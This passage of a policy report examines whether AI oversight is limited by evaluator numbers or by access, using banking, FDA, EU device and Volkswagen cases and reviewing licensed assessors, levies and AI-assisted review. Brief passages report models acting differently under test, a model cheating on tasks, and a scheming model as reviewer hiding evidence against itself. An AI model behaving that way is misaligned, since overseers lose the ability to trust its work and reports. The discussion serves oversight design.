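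The findings of small teams are the best reply to Krell. The Hugging Face investigators spent a combined 18 working days on site, the monitoring test took about six person-weeks, and the study at Anthropic took about 28. The total is about 37 person-weeks, less than one person works in a year. This excludes preparation and the developers' own labour, but it is still very little work for three findings of this importance.

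Mowshowitz writes that the Anthropic study also led many people to expect rapid AI progress sooner. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Hugging Face investigation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly, because the companies had been saying much the same thing.

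But changing experts' minds is different from auditing a company. A small team can show that a problem exists by finding it once. To assure the public that no serious problem exists, it would have to check most of the places where one could be, and none of these teams claimed to have done that. Krell is therefore right about full audits, but the case for small teams is strong for narrower investigations.

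He proposed that Anthropic add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. Whether that would help more than relaxing the restrictions on the existing six evaluators depends on what they leave undone and why. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess at OpenAI. If it also states, for each one, whether it lacked people, time, permission or a working method, its two reports could be better evidence on this than any case so far.

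## What other regulated industries show

In 1983, a regional supervisor of American savings banks lost most of its staff but kept all its legal powers. This let researchers see how much difference the missing staff had made, which Stein and colleagues' staff counts could not show. Nobody has yet made a similar comparison in AI oversight by giving two evaluation teams of different sizes the same access to an AI company.

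### Two supervisors for almost 500 savings banks

Savings banks, also called savings and loan associations, mostly lent people money to buy homes. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In September 1983, the one responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas hurriedly moved from Little Rock to Dallas and offered its employees little help with relocating. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) report in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* that 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Nine of the other eleven were clerks or administrative staff, which left two people to supervise almost 500 savings banks across 550,000 square miles. A few years later, each supervisor was normally responsible for at most three savings banks.

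Supervisors usually pay most attention to the riskiest banks, so comparing closely supervised banks with others could make supervision appear to cause risk. The Dallas case avoids this problem because the office moved to be near a major airport, which was unrelated to the banks' condition. The federal rules for savings banks were also the same in every district. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore compare federally chartered savings banks in the five states with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the move.

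A separate group of examiners, employed from Washington, mostly stayed. They checked the books for breaches of the rules but had no authority to question what a loan was really worth, which was the supervisors' job. The move disrupted the examiners' work too. Examinations per savings bank fell by 28 percent, and many of those that remained lasted less than a day instead of the usual several days.

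| Measure | Change compared with savings banks in other districts |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments | Higher by 3.5 to 5 percent of assets on average, and by over 7 percent at the end of 1985 |
| Growth | 15 to 21 percent faster over about two years |
| Reported capital (the cushion against losses) | Higher by 0.2 to 0.4 percent of assets |
| Capital without accounting devices | Lower by about 1 percent of assets |

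These changes were large, because the average savings bank in the mid-1980s had capital of only about 3.5 percent of its assets. Modest losses on the extra loans could have wiped that out. But judging only by the capital figures they reported, the banks appeared to be getting slightly safer.

In early 1986, other districts lent the Dallas office 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Many savings banks had their first thorough examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76 percent from the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The extra risk-taking stopped, even though the visiting staff knew nothing about the local banks beforehand. Oversight in this case depended on how many staff were available.

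Kandrac and Schlusche also estimate that the loss of supervisors caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. They call this calculation naive because it assumes that each kind of risk raised the chance of failure as much in these states as elsewhere. They have more direct evidence that supervisors let failing savings banks stay open longer in the Dallas district, where those that failed were about three times as likely as others to have been short of the required capital a year earlier.

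Falling oil prices don't seem to explain the increase in risk-taking, even though Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Savings banks in Arkansas took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, though neither state produced much oil. Commercial banks in the Dallas district had different supervisors and showed no such increase. In the 2017 version of their study, Kandrac and Schlusche also paired 167 savings banks in the district with similar ones elsewhere and got nearly the same result.

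The supervisor could not quickly replace the people it had lost. Bank Director, a trade magazine, says that training replacements would take years, even though Dallas was the region's financial capital. The federal government also ordered staff cuts at the end of 1983, and the office needed an exemption to recruit more examiners.

The study suggests that counting what evaluators find may understate their value. Much of the benefit of supervision came from loans that savings banks didn't make while supervisors were watching. If AI developers respond similarly, an embedded team that reports few problems might still be preventing some.

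### Paying for more drug reviewers

A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Reviews were slow in the 1980s, partly because the FDA had too few staff. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies for reviews, starting at $100,000 for an application with clinical data. By 2002 the fees brought in $149.1 million a year. The FDA's white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* says the staff working on new drugs grew from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004.

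Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2000. Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of money seemed to matter much more than whether it came from industry or taxpayers. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003), the number of reviewers had already been growing quickly for about five years before the industry fees began, because Congress had increased the FDA's budget. The researchers calculated that if staffing had stayed at its 1980 level, approval would still have taken around 24 months in the 1990s, rather than the 14 months or so it took by the end of the decade.

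The evidence is weaker than in the savings-bank case because other things changed at the same time as staffing. In *Commands and Estimates*, a set of notes on the study's statistics, Carpenter acknowledges that the researchers could not separate the effect of staff from the effects of those other changes. His alternative models put the gain at 2.4 to 6.0 months per 100 staff.

In return for the fees, the FDA also had to meet deadlines, reviewing 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 percent of priority ones within six. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004) estimated the effect of the laws as a whole. Approval times were already falling by 1.7 percent a year, which would have brought them from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. They fell to 14.2, so Berndt and colleagues credited the laws with about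 two-thirds of the improvement. Their estimate doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the deadlines.

The figure of 3.3 months is also a poor guide to large increases in staff. The FDA added 1,226 people between 1992 and 2004. Multiplying this by the estimate gives

1,226 ÷ 100 × 3.3 ≈ 40 months

which is longer than the average approval had taken in the first place. Each additional reviewer must therefore have saved less time than the one before. An AI regulator would probably see the same pattern, with the first few specialists making the most difference.

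Faster reviews aren't necessarily better. Carpenter and colleagues did not study the quality of the reviews or later recalls. Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008) describes a later study that linked faster approvals to more safety withdrawals and severe warnings. If a government funded AI evaluations with industry fees and set tight deadlines, it might similarly get faster evaluations that miss more problems.

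The FDA lost a fifth of its review staff in 2025, according to Gingery's *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025* (2026). Yet it met nearly all its deadlines for novel products that year, according to Silverman and Pham's *It's About Time* (2026). But the FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026) reports that the agency completed 78 percent of all drug approvals on time in the second half of 2025, compared with 85 to 90 percent in the past.

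FDA decisions then fell only slightly, from 85 in the first half of 2025 to 79 in the first half of 2026. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) quotes the consultant Steven Grossman, who calls approvals "lagging indicators" because they reflect how well the agency was working months before. He also thinks that some staff rushed to finish pending work as the layoffs began. Bilodeau reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (November 2026) that the staff shortage was affecting drug developers and was unlikely to end soon.

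A regulator that loses staff can therefore keep its most visible work on schedule for a year or more, perhaps by neglecting advice to companies and other work without a deadline. An AI evaluator that still publishes reports on time may likewise already be short of staff. Recovery is also slow. GAO, the audit office of Congress, warned in the 1990s that the fees might take several years to have an effect because the FDA had to hire and train people first.

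### Too few certifiers for medical devices

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies certify most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. Manufacturers pay them, and national authorities decide which companies may do the work. This is close to the system of independent verification organisations that some people want for AI.

The EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017, after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. A certifier, known as a notified body, had approved the company's quality system. The new law therefore required every certifier to reapply for permission to work, under tougher conditions, and required manufacturers to get new certificates for devices already on sale.

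The EU's new medical device rules applied from May 2021, but too few certifiers were authorised to work under them by then. The European Commission counted 36 when it proposed a delay in January 2023, while the old system had about 80 at its peak. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications under the new rules, and certifiers had issued about 2,000 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, so hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe.

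In March 2023, the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, provided manufacturers applied by May 2024. The certifiers had all the access they needed, since a manufacturer that withheld its files would get no certificate. Certifiers were in short supply, but the Commission also blamed manufacturers for preparing too slowly, and many applications were incomplete.

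The case partly supports those who say that a mandate would create auditors. The number of approved certifiers rose to about 50 within two years of the extension. But the law's timetable depended on having these certifiers from the start, and the deadline had to be extended when they weren't there. Regulators could have approved more certifiers sooner by relaxing the conditions, but they would have risked a return to the kind of careless checking that had led to the new law.

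AI legislation could easily repeat this. If a law required every frontier model to have a certificate before release and only three organisations could issue one, the government would have to delay models for reasons unrelated to safety or suspend the requirement, and it would be under great pressure to suspend it. A law that first required certificates only for the most capable models, and covered others as more assessors qualified, would be easier to keep in force.

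### How five people caught Volkswagen

The best-known success of a small outside team is the discovery that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for its diesel cars. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on American roads. The team had five members, two of them graduate students, and a grant that press accounts usually put at $50,000.

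Engineers fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them in California, taking one as far as Seattle. Of the two Volkswagens, one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The results were so bad that the engineers first suspected their equipment. When California's air regulator tested the two Volkswagens in its laboratory, both passed.

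Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars worldwide with software that recognised the official test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during it. More technicians running the usual laboratory tests would just have produced more passes.

The engineers had no special access, since anyone could have rented the cars. The case is therefore weaker support than it looks for the view that access matters more than staff. Official laboratories had more people, more money and legal authority over the manufacturer, and they too could have driven the cars on a road. The university team added a test that the software didn't recognise, so in the terms used for AI evaluations, the regulators had lacked a method.

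AI models that behave differently when they suspect a test create a similar problem, and outsiders can sometimes respond in much the same way, by making their tests look more like ordinary use. But while anyone can measure a car's exhaust, a developer's internal AI agents work on private machines, and only the developer has their records. To find out what those agents do outside tests, an evaluator needs the developer's permission or a legal right of access.

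The engineers also could not establish why the cars polluted so much. They published their results in May 2014, and Volkswagen spent over a year offering technical explanations. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval from its next diesel models. A team of five could find the discrepancy, but getting an answer required a public body with staff who understood engines, and with the power to keep cars off the market.

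### Examiners stationed inside large banks

Krell objected that METR's six-person team at Anthropic was far smaller than the teams of examiners at large banks. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that about 110 examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. About 70 came from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and about 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

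JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees at the time, so it had roughly one examiner for every 2,400. At that ratio, six evaluators would be enough for a company of about 14,000 people. By headcount alone, METR's team is less obviously too small than Krell suggests, at least for a developer with several thousand employees. But bank examiners can also rely on the standard financial reports that banks file every quarter and on annual audits by accountants, while METR's team has to work out much of what to measure as it goes along.

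Even with 110 people, regulators left gaps in their oversight of JPMorgan. In 2012 the bank lost more than $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office, which managed its spare cash. According to the *Times*, regulators had put no examiners in that unit's offices in London or New York. This fits Krell's experience that auditors find real problems where they look and learn nothing about the rest. It also suggests that putting a few more examiners in those offices would have helped more than a general increase in staff.

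Moving examiners to some firms can leave gaps in the oversight of others. The Federal Reserve shifted supervisors' time towards the largest banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, estimate that this increased average risk across all banks. The choice may still have been right, since the failure of a large bank does more damage. Evaluators face a similar tradeoff when they put most of their experienced people inside one AI developer.

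Bank examiners and embedded evaluators differ even more in legal powers than in numbers. The law lets national bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Their agencies can fine the bank, remove its executives and order it to change its practices. METR's team sees what Anthropic has agreed to show it and can't order the company to do anything.

METR does, though, have more freedom to publish its findings than bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential. Confidentiality does less harm in banking because the examiners' own agency can act on the report. An AI evaluator without such an agency behind it relies mainly on publicity, so the same restrictions would limit its influence much more.

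A new bank examiner in the United States typically takes three to five years to become fully qualified. Recruits take courses and examinations, but they learn much of the job by helping experienced colleagues inside banks. If AI evaluators needed as long, a class that started now would qualify around 2030. Many will need less time because they have already worked with frontier models. But if on-site learning matters as much for them as for bank examiners, developers that admit only a few senior evaluators will slow the training of new ones.

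### Where the parallels weaken

The cases that show the value of staff all come from industries where the law already required companies to give regulators access. Savings banks had to let supervisors in, and drug companies had to submit their trial data or give up the American market. These cases therefore show how staff numbers affect oversight once access is secure. They are useful guides for the EU AI Office, which has legal powers but too few people. They are much less useful for UK AISI, because AI companies could respond to a larger team by refusing further access, an option savings banks did not have.

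Supervisors also largely agreed on what counted as a risk. Before 1980, federal rules required savings banks to hold capital worth 3 percent of an ordinary home mortgage but 7 or 8 percent of a commercial property or construction loan. A supervisor sent from Chicago in 1986 could read a Texas bank's accounts and know which loans to worry about. AI evaluators have no comparable list of risks, so 250 of them sent to a developer might not agree on what to look for.

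Drugs and bank loans also change more slowly than AI models. A drug remains the same molecule throughout a 14-month review, and a construction loan stays in a bank's accounts for years, but an AI developer could replace its leading model several times in 14 months. The FDA's extra reviewers achieved a large improvement by the standards of medicine. With a comparable improvement in AI, reviewers could still produce a thorough report on a model that nobody used any more. Reviewing a developer's methods and staff decisions would help, because these probably change less often than its models.

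The choice of cases may also make small teams look more effective than they are. The Volkswagen case is famous because the engineers found a problem. Other small teams may have tested other products just as carefully and missed problems that nobody has discovered since, so no one can count those failures.

Late oversight could still limit the damage in these industries. The borrowed supervisors reached the savings banks more than two years after the Dallas office lost its staff, and the extra risk-taking stopped. Volkswagen could repair or buy back its cars. Evaluators who arrive late at an AI developer may persuade it to withdraw a dangerous model, but they can't recover a copy that someone has already stolen.

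## Ways to get more oversight from scarce experts

In 1986 the Dallas supervisor of savings banks could borrow 250 people from other districts because they already did the same job. AI oversight has no such reserve of trained people, so most proposals try to create one or to get more checks from existing evaluators. Governments could license private assessors, make developers pay into a common fund, borrow experts from their employers, or have AI systems do more of the testing. Licensing has advanced furthest, and California and Illinois passed laws on private auditors in 2026.

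### Licensed private assessors

Under the IVO model, a government sets the safety results it wants and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. These organisations compete for developers' business. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay critical of the idea, credits the law professor Gillian Hadfield with developing it under the name "regulatory markets". Supporters argue that agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. They say private assessors are closer to the technology, and that competition should make them keep their methods current.

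Using private assessors mainly adds staff, because they are not bound by civil-service pay scales and hiring procedures. How much oversight they provide depends on whether developers have to hire them and what they are allowed to see.

| | Who may assess | Who pays | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Auditors that the state designates as IVOs | The developer may pay market rates | Nothing; hiring an IVO is voluntary |
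| California's AB 1405 | Any auditor that registers with the state | The developer may pay reasonable fees | Nothing new |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A competent third party without conflicts of interest | The developer hires the auditor | Have an annual audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill), large developers | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The developer | Have an annual audit |
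| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | An IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce | The developer hires the IVO | Have continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

California's SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide what an independent verification organization (IVO) must be able to do. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must show enough technical expertise and explain which tests and methods they would use. They can take money from the company they assess if the amount doesn't depend on the result. The law gives them no right to enter a company or test a model. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

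Developers have one modest reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. AI Frontiers describes an earlier proposal that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an approved organisation's standards. That would have given developers a much stronger reason to hire an IVO, but also made carelessly issued certificates much more dangerous. Connecticut has chosen a middle option, a pilot with up to five IVOs whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

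From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell audits of whether a company's internal controls comply with California law. Registration proves little about skill, since auditors mostly supply a description of their services, their procedures and any certificates they hold. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) does require each audit team to have the necessary expertise collectively, but it also lets licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules instead of some of the new ones. Accounting firms should therefore find it easy to enter the market, even if they employ no one who can test a frontier model.

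Its conflict-of-interest rules exclude fewer people than they might have. A former employee has to wait 12 months before auditing a company only if they had a material role in whatever the audit covers. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one while the audit is under way. This makes auditing more attractive to people who hope to join a developer later, but it also makes it easier to suspect them of being lenient with the companies they audit.

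AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access, but it requires them to tell the company about any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access they had. If companies published these statements, outsiders could see how often a developer's refusal, rather than the auditor's own limits, left something unchecked.

Of the three states with frontier safety laws (California, New York and Illinois), only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. Compliance auditors can do most of this work without the scarcer specialists in dangerous abilities. They need to see internal documents, so the audit should also reveal more than the developer's public reports. But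 a developer with a weak safety plan could presumably pass by following that plan.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would have one set of people check whether a developer follows its safety plan and another check whether the plan is good enough. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

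Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether they were keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low, including risks from models they use only internally.

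The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give both kinds of assessor a right to see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, as far as their work reasonably requires. Developers could impose security measures, such as making auditors read documents on the premises. A very large developer that refused its IVO access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Neither of California's laws has similar provisions.

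The bill also deals with scarcity better than Europe's medical-device law did. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government licensed the first one "with capacity to accept an engagement". This should prevent the requirement from taking effect before any assessor exists. However, an IVO with room for only one client would start the one-year period for every developer. The annual compliance audits would begin a year after the law passed, whether or not enough auditors were available.

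An IVO could subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the result, so several IVOs could share one group of biologists. The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. This might keep small non-profits in the market, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt them, but it also removes a reason for IVOs to be careful.

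The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own requirements for auditing frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this provision is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. States would lose the power to demand more than Congress does, but scarce auditors would be less likely to repeat each other's work. If three governments each required a separate audit of six developers, auditors would have to do 18 audits instead of six.

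States can avoid much of this duplication themselves. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois must list any federal audit rules at least as strict as its own, so that meeting the federal rules can count as meeting the state's. Under SB 813, California's agency must accept equivalent reports where practicable.

### The recommendations of California's experts

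The four experts whom California's governor had asked for advice reported on 18 November 2026. They supported licensed assessors, as expected of a panel that included Hadfield. They recommended that the state require independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). This would go well beyond SB 813, which does not require developers to hire assessors.

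The panel also wanted California to license IVOs and to revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical skill. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel asked the state to consider having officials assign assessors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them. If officials chose the assessor, a company could not punish a critical assessor by hiring a different one next time.

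Other recommendations would give the government more to do. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) says that the 85-page report also aims to keep audits from becoming "regulatory theater". Licensed assessors could help with the audits, but the state would need skilled officials available at short notice to understand the incident reports and decide whether to shut down a model.

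### Would assessors compete to be lenient?

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that competing IVOs would meet the government's minimum standard as quickly and cheaply as possible, because their clients would want that. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government had certified these agencies, but banks could still shop around among them.

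Penalties came too late to change the rating agencies' behaviour. Scholl thinks that an agency that refused to take part would have lost business at once, while one that gave bad ratings faced no penalties for about a decade, and the eventual penalties never threatened its survival. Accountants sometimes face only small penalties too. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, were fined just $745,000. Buyers don't always make up for weak penalties. A building's buyer wants it to be safe from fire, but a company that buys an AI product may care more about its features than about risks that fall mostly on other people.

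Supporters value flexibility. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a non-profit that has drafted model IVO legislation, welcomes the prospect of a competitive market of assessors. The bill also directly addresses Scholl's argument. It would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

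This threat is stronger than a small fine, but it works only if someone notices the failure. An IVO could approve bad safety plans for years before anything went wrong. A shortage of assessors would also make the threat less credible. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. If only three IVOs had licences, revoking one might leave two or three developers without an assessor.

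A shortage also makes price competition less of a problem, because assessors with more work than they can handle don't need to win clients by being lenient. Scholl's objection should therefore become stronger as more IVOs enter the market. The main exception is an assessor that wants access to one particular company, since that company can still choose a more lenient one.

Assigning assessors at random would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl replies that it would also end the competition that is supposed to make IVOs improve their methods. That trade-off seems worthwhile while the field is small. Officials could also assign more work to the assessors whose reports proved most reliable, though they would need enough expertise to identify them.

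AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose its own money, so it has more reason to be strict than an assessor does. But insurers would need the same scarce experts to price the risk, and developers would have to give them enough information to do so.

All these schemes still need public experts. Licensing should reduce the number a government has to hire, but those it does hire have to be good. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. They would then have to decide whether every part of an applicant's plan was adequate, which takes someone who could have designed a good plan themselves. They would also have to rule on disputed redactions within 30 days of a request. Even running a register takes money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*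 (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the state's register of auditors and handling reports of misconduct.

### Levies and pooled funds

Under most of these laws, developers pay assessors directly. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies instead pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company at the time. An assessor that worked with a single company would have to move on after a set period.

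A government could make such payments compulsory and base them on revenue. Suppose six developers together earn $120 billion a year (an invented figure) and the levy is 0.1 percent:

0.001 × $120 billion = $120 million a year

| Use | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at METR's top salary | 72 × $503,000 | $36 million |
| Agent runs for 20 evaluations, at the high estimate | 20 × $3.1 million | $62 million |
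| Test material, offices and everything else | Remainder | $22 million |

A levy of $1 for every $1,000 a developer earned would raise far more each year than METR received in 2024. It would provide money and compute and let evaluators plan beyond the next donation, but it would not immediately add 72 evaluators. METR has found that it can raise money faster than it can hire, so a sudden $120 million might at first go mostly towards higher salaries for the same people. The fund would do more good in its early years if it paid for training and new tests as well as assessments.

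A levy on revenue would raise almost nothing from a young company that trained a dangerous model before it earned much. A levy on capital spending would cover a company that built its own data centres but could miss one that rented its computers. The FRONTIER Act's definition of AI development spending avoids both problems because it covers training costs however a company accounts for them. However, it also includes spending on security and evaluation, so a levy based on it would slightly penalise a developer for doing more of its own safety work.

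California's experts suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, which would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This might give evaluators computing power for work on public models, but a developer that paid for a more thorough audit would also pay a larger surcharge, a drawback that a levy on revenue doesn't have.

Koivula and Tlaie recognise that money would not be enough and say that assessors also need sufficient access and a protected way to report interference.

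### Borrowed experts

Secondments let people work temporarily for another organisation without giving up their jobs. An agency can use them to borrow, within weeks, an expert who might never agree to leave a company or university. The total number of experts stays the same, so secondments help most when the expert's usual work is less urgent than the agency's.

A university biologist is fairly easy to lend. An engineer from an AI developer would know more about frontier models, but their career would still depend on that company. Sending them to examine a competitor would keep them from judging their own employer, but few companies want a rival's employee reading their internal documents. It would be safer for these engineers to help design tests or train public officials. SB 813 does roughly this by requiring the state to include engineers from competing companies in the groups that advise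 it on standards.

The Institute for Law & AI has proposed a reserve of experts whom the US government could call on in an AI emergency. The main benefit of a reserve is that officials could handle security clearances and conflicts of interest from shareholdings in advance. If an agency started recruiting only on the day of an incident, many of the experts would arrive after the incident was over.

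If 100 people each agreed to serve for four weeks a year, they would provide 400 weeks of work, the same as ten full-time staff who each work 40 weeks. This would add only a little to ordinary oversight, but in an emergency all 100 could work during the same month. Stein and colleagues' interviewees estimated that bringing out one model's dangerous abilities would take at most 100 people working for a month, so a reserve of that size could just about have enough people for this.

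The group might be much smaller in practice, because METR, the developers and other governments would also want the same people after a serious incident, and many would already be working on it in their regular jobs. Each member would need to agree in advance who had first claim on their time. Members would also need practice, because someone who last tested a frontier model two years ago might spend most of the four weeks catching up.

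### AI systems as testers

AI systems already do some of an evaluator's work. They can run tests and mark answers to questions that have a clear solution. They can also analyse more records than people could read in the time available, as in the Hugging Face investigation.

Automating only the running of tests would save little. Apollo Research estimated that this might be 10 percent of the total effort. If AI did all of it at no cost in staff time, the same team could complete

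1 ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 1.11

times as many evaluations, or 11 percent more. A larger gain would have to come from designing tests and interpreting results.

AI has so far done badly at designing tests. In a November 2026 study by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. One likely reason is that AI companies have improved their models most on work that a computer can check automatically, such as coding and mathematics. Newsroom America notes that training that relies on such checks is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. A good evaluation is hard to define in advance, and its designers may not know until much later whether it measured the right thing. The study's finding comes from one organisation with high standards, but evaluators planning for next year can't count on AI for their most difficult work.

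Using AI to read records is more promising. Suppose a developer has a million records of what its AI agents did, and 100 of them show serious misbehaviour. An AI reviewer finds 90 of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless records. People would then have to check about 1,090 records instead of a million. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about four and a half weeks. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 1 percent, they would have to check about 10,090 records, which would take 42 weeks. In both cases, they would not see the ten records of misbehaviour that the AI missed. The labour saved therefore depends heavily on how often the AI flags harmless records.

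Evaluators can estimate how many problems an AI reviewer misses by planting known examples among the real records. If they hide 50 and it finds 45, it probably catches about nine in ten problems of that kind. It might still miss kinds of problems that nobody thought to plant.

The best AI reviewer may be the model under test or a closely related one. It could share the tested model's blind spots, and a scheming model might deliberately overlook evidence against itself. METR has caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on difficult tasks, so evaluators can't assume that a capable model will perform assigned tasks honestly.

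Using a rival developer's model would reduce this risk, but the evaluator would have to send one company's secrets to another's computers. An open-weight model on the evaluator's own machines would avoid that problem, though it would usually be less capable. For the most sensitive records, the developer would probably insist on running the reviewer itself, and the evaluator would need a way to confirm that the developer had run the right model on all the records.

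Heavier automation would also make METR more dependent on free tokens from developers unless somebody else paid for them. Part of the levy could pay for these tokens.

### What would work without new access rights

| Remedy | What it could do under existing rights | What would need a right of access |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed assessors | Assess companies that invite them; judge published safety plans | Assess a company that refuses |
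| Levy or pooled fund | Pay for new tests, human comparison times and work on public models | Obtain more time with an unreleased model |
| Borrowed experts | Help agencies that already have legal powers; design tests | Investigate a private incident against a developer's wishes |
| Automation | Test public models more often; search published documents | Search a developer's internal records |

All four remedies would help the EU AI Office immediately, because it already has the legal powers. Its safety staff could use borrowed experts, outside assessors and automated reading to check the answers developers send. UK AISI and CAISI would gain less, because they can already work with public models but can do less when a company refuses them access.

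Some remedies would also run out of useful work sooner than others. A fund could spend years paying for better tests on public models before it needed anything from a developer. An IVO can do less without developers. If California designated ten IVOs under SB 813 and only two developers wanted an assessment, most of the IVOs would have no frontier developer to assess, even though assessors are thought to be scarce.

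An audit law that included a right of access would prevent that. The FRONTIER Act shows how legislators could write such a right, with security measures for the developer and penalties for refusing access. California's experts want compulsory testing from training onwards, which would be hard to enforce without a similar right. From 7 December, the state's legislators can introduce bills to create one.
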